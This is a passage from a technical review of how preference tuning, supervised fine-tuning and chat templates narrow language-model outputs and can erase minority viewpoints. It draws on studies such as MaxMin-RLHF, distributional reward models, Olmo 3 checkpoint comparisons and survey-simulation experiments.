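Preference data can favour the majority even when raters have no taste for the typical, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it brings an average gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer the answer that leaves it out. If the model was equally likely to mention or omit the grant before tuning, the tuned model would mention it 6% of the time at β = 0.5.

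With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons of more than two answers provably ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The reward model ranks Y first, because Y beats the other answers 70% of the time on average and X only 60%, even though most raters prefer X.

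| Answer | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest reward, although most raters put X first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures predicts that 58% of raters would choose Y over X, but only 40% do. If Z never appeared, X would win by 60 to 40. Pooling therefore does not always favour the majority's first choice, and the outcome depends on which answers the raters see.

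Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranking matches average benefit if disagreement affects every answer in the same way. But in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Borda count tends to give too little weight to people with strong preferences, which hurts the low-income students. The researchers add that favouring people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

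### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward serves a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, and it applies only when one reward is used for everyone.

One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on data that mixed the two groups in different proportions.

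| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. Its accuracy on those choices fell only slightly further in more lopsided mixtures.

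Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts the users into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, refits each reward model on its own users, and repeats. In the larger experiments, this sorted every user correctly by the fourth round. Preference tuning then works on the group that the current policy serves worst:

maximise over π the smallest value of J_u(π) across groups u

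where J_u is the usual objective with group u's reward. The next table gives win rates against the untuned model, Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of simulated groups, with GPT-4 as judge. Each cell lists the first group and then the second, which is the minority in the top row.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 10:1 data | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
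| One reward, 1:1 data | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for the second group. The middle row is a fairer comparison because the MaxMin-RLHF clustering experiments used equal numbers of users from each group, and there the gains are 2 to 8 points. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points because there were only 50 test prompts, so the consistent direction across three pairs is stronger evidence than any one figure.

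Improving the outcome for the worst-off group does not necessarily preserve its answer. In the 70/25/5 example, suppose each group values its own answer at 1 point and the others at 0. With no KL penalty, the MaxMin solution gives A, B and C a third each, which is far more than C's 5% share of the population. But if everyone also values a bland fourth answer at 0.4 points, the MaxMin solution gives that answer every time, and all three original modes disappear.

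### Rewards that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. In their simplest version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that divides raters gets a large σ. They tested the idea on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores in the helpful data and 77% in the harmless data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labels. The method had detected the conflict without any information about which goal a rater had in mind.

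They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. In a version that predicts a set of score levels, this reduced how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one from 32% to 13%. The rate for a standard reward model was 25%. This rule suits safety, but it would give a low score to any minority view that some raters strongly dislike. Protecting such views requires using the distribution differently, such as by keeping several disputed answers available.

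*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found real differences in preference between annotators in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. Standard reward models favoured one response about as firmly in these cases as when annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. Distributional reward models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

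Much of this disagreement concerns style. Length was a factor in 38% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, while errors were a factor in 14% and 24%. A pooled reward may therefore erase short answers or a minority's preferred format more often than it erases an opinion.

### Who gives the feedback

The result of a vote also depends on who votes. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones.

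| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links choices to individual annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM recruited people in 75 countries, but more than 65% of them are white and more than 40% live in the United States or Britain (Agarwal, Shukla et al., *PLURAL*, 2026). Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

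Some developers discarded the annotator disagreement they collected. HelpSteer2 first appeared with only average scores, and its developers left out the examples on which annotators disagreed most. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a later release includes the individual ratings. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements for each example. Four annotators per pair would miss a view held by 5% of people 81% of the time, while 25 would miss it 28% of the time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues also found that reward models tracked human ratings less well where annotators' tastes diverged. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the earlier paper's claims about how alike models' outputs are, which are separate from its finding about ratings.

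Adding annotators can't help preserve a minority view if none of the responses they compare express it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they wanted a chatbot's answers to reflect. They also sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models at temperature 1. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values. When they asked one model to write four responses with diverse values, 60% of the sets contained such a response.

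They then trained models towards particular values, using an AI judge to pick the winner in each set. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance. With the diverse candidates, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge chose the winners and scored the results, these figures indicate what models can learn from the comparisons, but they don't measure how satisfied people would be. Sampling choices can also remove a minority mode from the next round of preference data. In the running example, C would appear in 19% of sets of four at its original 5% share, but in only 1.8% after sharpening at T = 0.5.

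Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a survey of values. They took 100 respondents in each of 20 countries and had language models turn their answers into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. In the five countries they checked, the differences between respondents in the comparisons stayed close to those in the survey. But they then tuned one model per country and judged it by its distance from the national average, or by whether people found its answers typical of their country. A model could do well on both tests while losing every minority view within the country.

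### Data or objective?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues present typicality bias as a more fundamental cause of mode collapse than the optimisation process that Xiao and colleagues blame. But both causes contribute in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' own formula, because the power 1 + α/β depends on α, which comes from the data, and β, which comes from the objective. The same bias therefore does more damage when β is lower.

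Biased raters can't be the whole explanation. In GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs with the numbers 1 and 2, nearly all settled on one number without any human ratings. In another failure, preference-tuned models degenerate into using a tiny vocabulary. *ECHO* (2026) traces this to a shift that training adds to the model's internal activations. Subtracting half of that shift's effect on the logits reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts, without changing the preference data. Because this failure makes the text incoherent, it is weak evidence about how coherent minority answers disappear.

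Skobelev and colleagues point out that, unlike random error, typicality bias, pooling and the pull of the objective persist as the number of comparisons grows. In their experiments, adding data did bring diversity closer to the human level when they fine-tuned directly on human answers, without a reward or a vote.

To separate the explanations, researchers could tune one model on two versions of the same comparisons, at several values of β. One version would be the original, and the other would be reweighted so that likelihood no longer predicted the winner among equally good responses. If typicality bias is the main cause, the model tuned on the reweighted version should keep much more variety, and the gap should widen as β falls. If the training process is the main cause, both tuned models should lose variety at similar rates.

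Researchers need to test the effect of pooling annotators' choices separately, because reweighting for likelihood would leave the majority's votes in place. Using prompts with ten or more annotators, they could tune one model on everyone's choices and another on the same number of choices from people who usually dissent, then count how often each model produces the dissenters' preferred answer. If that answer is rare in both models, outvoting did not remove it.

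## Which stage of post-training removes diversity

Post-training has up to three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning with RLHF or DPO comes next, and developers often add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The previous two sections explained why preference tuning should narrow a model's outputs, and measurements confirm that it often does. In the most detailed study, however, SFT removed more diversity than preference tuning, and how much it removes seems to depend on whose answers the model imitates.

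### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on human summaries and then by RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version at T = 1.

The RLHF summaries of a given post varied much less, both in wording (EAD) and in meaning (mean embedding distance). A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries to be better, even for news articles, which the RLHF model had not been trained on.

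Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF. The reward model alone can't explain this, because when the researchers drew 16 summaries for each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the results varied across posts at least as much as ordinary SFT summaries.

Early tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect this result is due to their diversity measures, which work best on outputs of about a sentence, because the answers in these tests were much longer.

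Raising β reduced diversity further, even though it should have kept the model closer to the SFT version. With a large enough β, the best policy is the SFT model itself, with all its variety, so this result presumably reflects how training behaved at the values tested and not the policy it would have converged to.

The diversity comparison began with the SFT model, so it does not show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

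### Three lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could measure that earlier loss because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model after every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, drawing 16 outputs per prompt. Apart from the base model, the checkpoints belong to three lines:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. For SFT, they imitated about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
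- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT data consisted of about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much each stage changed mean embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

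| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT removes the most diversity in both of the first two lines, but DPO removes much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little diversity left to remove from the Think model.

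The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced diversity by 63 points on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program does, but by only 2 on WildBench, a set of requests from real users. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, DPO increased diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37.

RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity, partly because their training changed them less. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

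One RL-Zero model did improve greatly, solving about two thirds of HumanEval, another set of programming problems, while the base model solved less than a fifth. Its correct programs were almost as varied in structure as the base model's (0.58 against 0.59), but their mean embedding distance was lower (0.07 against 0.12). Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a skill without a large loss of structural variety, though this is a single case and the base model had few correct programs to compare.

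### Why the training data are the main suspect

SFT raises the probability of the answers in its training data, and a model that learns them well will reproduce their distribution. If two teachers nearly always solve a problem the same way, the student will too. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains the sharp drop in diversity in the Think line, whose two teachers also have related training histories.

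The best evidence for this comes from Olmo 3, whose Instruct line unusually went through two rounds of SFT. The first round produced the Think SFT model from the base model, and the second started from that Think model. Average diversity fell from 100% to 38% in the first round, then rose to 62% in the second, which used the same method on a different dataset.

That feature also keeps the comparison from proving the cause, because retraining a collapsed model on almost any new data might have restored some diversity. The Instruct data came from more sources, but they also lacked reasoning traces and included examples of calling outside software. The study shows that diversity varied with the data. Proving the cause would require training copies of one base model on the same prompts and changing only the number of teachers.

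Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip reasoning before answering, to test whether that reasoning caused the loss of diversity. They report no recovery on any task, but their own scores show some recovery for summaries.

| Task | Final Think model, with reasoning | Without reasoning | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
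| News (XSum) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety was probably error. Diversity barely changed on most other tasks, which supports the paper's claim that the narrowing is in the weights.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tests the effect of the data more directly. It compares models given SFT on either diverse or similar solutions, followed by identical reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on diverse solutions still worded their correct answers in more varied ways. The measure compares pairs of neighbouring words, so it doesn't show whether the models used different methods.

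*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also points to coverage in the data. In its simplified mathematical model, SFT generalizes to new problems if the methods they require are common enough in the training examples. Reinforcement learning in the same model ends with a balanced distribution across answers. Sinha and colleagues derived lopsided outcomes under different assumptions.

The amount of SFT matters as well. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares checkpoints from shorter and longer SFT.

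| Amount of SFT | Training loss | Entropy per token | Correct at first attempt | Gain from extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderate | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Too much | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

Going from moderate to excessive SFT improved first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by only 0.6 points, while the entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell by almost 90%. The model had nearly memorised its training answers.

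### More varied wording, more similar meaning

Post-training can make a model's wording more varied while its answers become more alike, as the earlier story-writing scores showed. The same happened on WildBench, where EAD (variety of wording) rose from 0.30 in the base model to 0.71 in the final Think model, while the mean embedding distance between answers fell from 0.34 to 0.17. For the stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective modes to 2.6.

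Part of the rise in EAD may come from the base model repeating itself at T = 0.6, since repeated phrases lower the score. At T = 1 with top-p = 0.7, the base model's stories scored 0.36, up from 0.23 at the usual settings but still far below the Think model's 0.80. On XSum and GSM8K, however, wording and meaning both became more uniform.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that SFT made a mathematics model's choice of next token more varied than the base model's, while reinforcement learning constrained it. This seems to contradict the Olmo figures, but the distinction between the two kinds of variety may explain it, since a model can have more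 ways to word each step and still reach the same few solutions. The test used 60 competition problems and did not compare the meaning of final answers.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, and the share varied by task. The first column of figures below gives the share of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to narrowing among correct answers. The second gives the share calculated by applying their method, described earlier, to the final Instruct model's average scores in their appendix.

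| Task | Reported share | Share from the appendix scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 83% | 91% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | 10% |

The columns roughly agree except on MBPP. Since 38% and 62% sum to 100%, the reported MBPP figure may be the share due to removed errors. The average structural distance between correct MBPP programs falls from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model and 0.59 in the Think model, which also suggests substantial narrowing.

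On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost diversity consisted of incorrect programs. This estimate is the least certain because the base model solved so few problems that its correct programs come from a small and probably easy subset.

Stories have no correct answer to check against, so an AI judge compared each model's stories with the base model's. It preferred those from the final Think and Instruct models 97.3% of the time. The base model is easy to beat because it was never trained to follow a writing prompt, but the result still shows why developers accept the loss of diversity.

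### SFT on human answers

If narrow data cause the loss of diversity at SFT, broader data should reverse it. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two Gemma and two Qwen models on human responses to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt contained a demographic group, a question and the answer options.

All four models were already instruction-tuned. After about 3,000 training examples, the median collision ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1, including the three models that had started between 1.6 and 2.9.

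Fine-tuning on a small dataset could move a model away from the human level of diversity. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to that level, but early in fine-tuning its ratio on the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, rose to 2.22 before recovering. A developer with only a few hundred human answers might therefore stop before the model recovers, which would take a few thousand.

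The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on programs people had submitted to coding contests and similar exercises. Before this fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were too similar, while both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios towards 1.

### Why closeness to the data limits the loss

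The survey result fits the earlier bound, by which the collision probabilities of the model and the target differ by at most the square root of D(target‖model). If the two distributions are close, even the best test will rarely tell whether two independent answers came from people or from the model. Checking whether the answers match is one such test, so matches must be about equally common among people and in the model.

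SFT reduces this divergence, because its average loss equals the target's entropy plus D(target‖model). In the 70/25/5 example, a divergence of 0.01 keeps the model's collision probability within 0.1 of the target's 0.555, so the ratio of the two is between 0.82 and 1.18. But that divergence still allows C to fall from 5% to about 2.5%.

Skobelev and colleagues also explain why imperfect training can make a model's answers either too similar or too varied. Random error tends to make them too similar. Suppose people split 50/50 and repeated training runs give 60/40 half the time and 40/60 the other half. The average is correct, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time, compared with 50% for people. Systematic error can make answers too varied, for instance when the model starts out spreading its probability too evenly and has not yet learned which answers are common.

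To check this, they trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights were too varied when trained on the least data and mostly too uniform when trained on more.

These results are compatible with the Olmo losses, because SFT moves a model towards the distribution of its training examples. Suppose two teachers together answer the running question 95/4.9/0.1. A student that copies them perfectly has a collision ratio of 1 against its teachers and 1.63 against the people who answer 70/25/5. Training on more answers from the same teachers would only bring a student closer to the teachers' distribution.

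Human data may not preserve diversity either if they come from a narrow group or give only one accepted answer per question. The survey experiments had an unusually clear target because many people answered the same multiple-choice question. For most prompts to a general assistant, there is no such record of how people would answer.

### The effect of chat templates

SFT also teaches a model to associate its new behaviour with a format. Chat systems wrap each request in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself makes the answers less diverse by giving five post-trained models the same requests with and without it, at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9.

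Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. Removing the template doubled Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mean embedding distance on one story-completion task, from 0.19 to 0.38. With the template, 1,024 requests for random news produced headlines overwhelmingly about science, while the plain request also produced headlines about sport, health and politics.

Meaningless markers in the same layout also reduced variety, as did the plain words "user" and "assistant". With the full template, next-token entropy was lower early in the answer, so the range of likely answers narrowed sooner. This suggests that SFT leaves some of the base model's variety in the weights but makes it hard to reach with an ordinary chat prompt.

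Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model themselves to separate the effects of training from those of prompting. The first two columns of numbers below show mean embedding distance on two story tasks, and the last two show accuracy.

| Training and prompt | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 26% | 18% |
| Template in both | 0.42 | 0.36 | 39% | 31% |
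| Template in training only | 0.55 | 0.47 | 24% | 16% |
| Template in neither | 0.53 | 0.40 | 44% | 31% |

Dropping the template only at the prompt raised diversity but also returned accuracy to roughly the base model's level. It seems to remove much of SFT's effect, good and bad. Some of the extra variety is therefore likely to be error, and Yun and colleagues did not measure diversity among good answers alone.

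Leaving the template out of training as well looks more promising. It kept the accuracy gains and most of the extra diversity on WritingPrompts, though less than a third of it on ROCStory. The test covers one small model and one dataset. Chat products also need some way to mark who is speaking, and the plain labels tested reduced diversity too.

This makes it harder to attribute a loss to one stage. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning but not the chat markers, so part of the 62% loss at SFT may appear only when those markers are present. SFT would still be the cause, because it gave the markers their effect.

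### What a higher temperature can restore

Karouzos and colleagues ran their temperature test only on the base model. Changing from that model's recommended settings, T = 1 and top-p = 0.7, to the study's T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95 lowered its mean embedding distance by 11%, so sampling settings can't explain most of the 62% drop. But the test doesn't show how much a higher temperature would diversify a post-trained model's answers, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that changes at sampling time cannot solve the problem alone.

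When Yun and colleagues raised the temperature on post-trained models, diversity increased much less with the chat template than without it. Raising the temperature in an ordinary chat format should therefore give only part of the gain that a plain prompt would.

The entropy figures from *When RL Fails after SFT* show why recovery gets harder as training continues. If each step were a choice between two tokens and entropy is in nats, the less likely token would have a probability of about 4.5% after moderate SFT and 0.36% after excessive SFT. Sampling at a temperature of 1.84 would raise the 0.36% back to 4.5%. But if the model also spreads 0.1% of its probability evenly over a thousand nonsensical tokens, the same temperature would raise their combined share to about 34%.

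At this temperature, min-p truncation with m = 0.01 would remove all the nonsensical tokens and leave the second token at 4.5%. This works only because the second token is still far more probable than any single nonsensical one.

Real fine-tuning also sharpens some choices more than others, while a sampler usually applies one temperature to every token. If SFT has put nearly all of a model's probability on one story setting but has barely changed its choice of adjectives, a temperature high enough to vary the setting will make the adjectives erratic. A lower temperature that suits the adjectives will leave nearly every story in the same setting.

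## Whether minority viewpoints disappear

Post-training removed more than half of Olmo 3's measured diversity, but we can't tell from that figure whether any particular opinion has disappeared. Suppose 5% of people oppose organ donation on religious grounds. A chatbot may never bring up their view unless a user asks for it, which is default collapse. It may be unable to express the view even when asked, which is steerability loss. It may also express the view in a way its holders would call a caricature. A model can have one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

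### Answers to neutral questions

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence of default collapse. It compares language models with Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned on human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, even though disapproval was very common among Americans.

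Later models also favor one side by default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, collected 719 questions from Pew polls since 2019 on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before the researchers trained it further, their model gave the liberal group's majority answer on 82% of the questions set aside for testing.

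Models resemble different groups on different topics. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that, on legal questions about what counts as reasonable, models answered more like older, white, male and more educated people.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a model seem to represent a group when it doesn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US census survey. The models favoured certain labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this preference, the answers moved closer to an even spread. A model that answers at random will seem to represent a group perfectly if the group splits 50/50 and badly if it splits 95/5, although the model has no information about either group. Random answering can't explain the 82%, because Dierking and colleagues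 showed each question in both orders, and a random model would agree with each group about half the time.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists and market research companies now use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person by traits such as age, sex and education, and ask the model to answer as that person. Comparing the model's answers with a real survey shows whether the model reproduces the disagreement within a group.

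Much minority opinion on abortion disappears when language models simulate survey respondents. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) divides respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey, into many demographic subgroups. In 40% of the real subgroups, more than 95% of people gave the same answer about abortion. When GPT-4 and the largest Llama model simulated the subgroups, 80% were that uniform. If some of the real subgroups contained only a few people, chance agreement would have inflated the 40%, and the true gap would be wider.

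Skobelev and colleagues measured collision ratios before fine-tuning and found that three of their four models gave more uniform answers than people did, while the fourth was close to the human level. The three uniform models did worst on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three surveys that covers many countries. Skobelev and colleagues also cite a larger test by Xie, Liang and colleagues, *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), which found reduced variety in 15 models across seven surveys.

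Models can shrink differences between groups as well as within them. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), four models estimated how norms differ between societies, and the estimated differences were less than half the measured ones.

A simulated population can match the real one on every question and still lose a minority. Suppose people split 50/50 on each of two questions, and their answers to the two are independent. Each of the four combinations then has 25% of the population. If 90% of a model's simulated people take the same side on both questions, each question can still split 50/50, but the two mixed combinations fall to 5% each. Religious voters who support abortion rights are one group that could be lost this way.

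*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found this pattern in 14,000 simulated respondents, each modelled on a real participant in the European Social Survey. Across 15 attitude questions, the real answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and the simulated ones along about five. The simulated answers were closer than the real ones to what was typical for a profile, and they barely tracked the individual participants.

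Consulting several models may not help much. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models played the role of people from different cultures and answered questions about emotions. On average, their ratings correlated more strongly with each other's (0.72) than with people's (0.47).

The missing answers are often still in the model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares asking the model for one answer per simulated person with asking it directly what share of a group would choose each option. The table gives each method's distance from the real distribution, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 means identical).

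| Survey | One answer at a time | Asking for the shares |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 |
| World Values Survey | 0.23–0.38 | about 0.037–0.046 |

The second column for the World Values Survey covers only models that gave usable answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, examines models' internal states instead. Estimates read from those states matched the answers of 22 demographic groups 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. A model can therefore hold fairly accurate information about what different groups believe but leave most of it out of its ordinary answers.

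### Asking for the missing view

If training changes only the view a model gives by default, a user can still get the other view by asking. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards one view also damages its ability to express the opposite one. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and checked by research students. Each question offers two reasonable answers from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from group loyalty to individual choice. Another runs from tolerating uncertainty to avoiding it, with questions such as whether a traveller should leave plans open or fix an itinerary.

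The researchers trained a separate copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, which made 12 copies. They kept back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. Each test question came with three kinds of prompt:

- A neutral prompt asked what the model would do.
- A steering prompt described one side's principle and ordered the model to follow it.
- A recognition prompt described the principle and asked only which answer matched it.

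A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model succeeded for both sides. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 before SFT, after SFT, and after a later repair.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
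| Default stance in free text (4 is balanced, 7 is fully the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Following instructions in free text (7 is full compliance) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The starting default is exactly balanced because it is an average over copies trained towards both ends. After SFT, the models picked the trained side's answer almost every time, whichever side the prompt asked for. Steerability was also about 1% on work and family, topics the training had not covered, so the models had evidently learned to favour a value and not just a set of answers.

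The free-text scores are much less alarming. When a prompt told the trained models to argue for the untrained side in their own words, their answers scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of 4. The models could still argue for the opposing view, though less fully, even though it would seem to have almost disappeared if judged by multiple choice alone.

### How the training method matters

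DPO shows most clearly that a model's default can collapse while the model stays steerable. Dierking and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini at several penalty strengths. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so their β of 20 is 0.05 here. The default collapsed almost completely at every setting. At β = 2, the model could still follow instructions for both sides on more than 80% of questions, but at β = 0.05 it could do so on less than 25%.

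With RLHF on Llama-3.1, the models chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions when the penalty weight β was 0.2, barely more than at the start, and on 92% when β was 0.001. Multiple-choice steerability fell at every setting, and faster when the penalty was weak. In free text the pattern nearly reversed, and final steerability was lowest at β = 0.1 (4.31) and higher at β = 0.001 (5.38). The multiple-choice figures at β = 0.1 are less reliable because the model put only 13% of its probability on the two answer letters combined.

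Disagreement in the preference data prevented the collapse only when the split was nearly even. The researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At β = 0.001, the models trained on 75/25 data chose the majority side on 93% of test questions, about the same as with unanimous data, while those trained on 55/45 data did so on 70%. With the 75/25 data, the reward model had scored the majority side higher on most questions, as if the other 25% were noise.

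### Unable or unwilling?

A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may be refusing, or it may not know which answer the other side would give. In the CDEval tests, on most questions where the instruction failed, the model also failed to recognize the other side's answer, so refusal explains only a small share of these failures.

Dierking and colleagues tested this link by repairing the collapsed Llama models with training on recognition questions alone, without ever instructing them to adopt a view. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%. The trained default mostly stayed in place, though it fell to 35% in one copy, and another copy's free-text answers were mostly unusable.

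This does not prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have carried over to the other. Recognition also isn't strictly necessary for steerability, since the untrained model followed both instructions on 88% of questions but recognised both answers on only 76%.

The Pew questions fit the explanation even less well. The researchers trained copies of the model towards very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, and recognition rose from 13% to 33% even though steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, and the models kept their trained side on 90% of questions. Recognition training therefore seems useful even where failed recognition was not the original problem.

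Developers of commercial chatbots combine many objectives and many sources of data, whereas each of these copies trained three times on some 220 to 250 questions that all pushed towards one value. The experiment shows what such consistent training can do, but not how much steerability any deployed model has lost.

### Flattened and misportrayed groups

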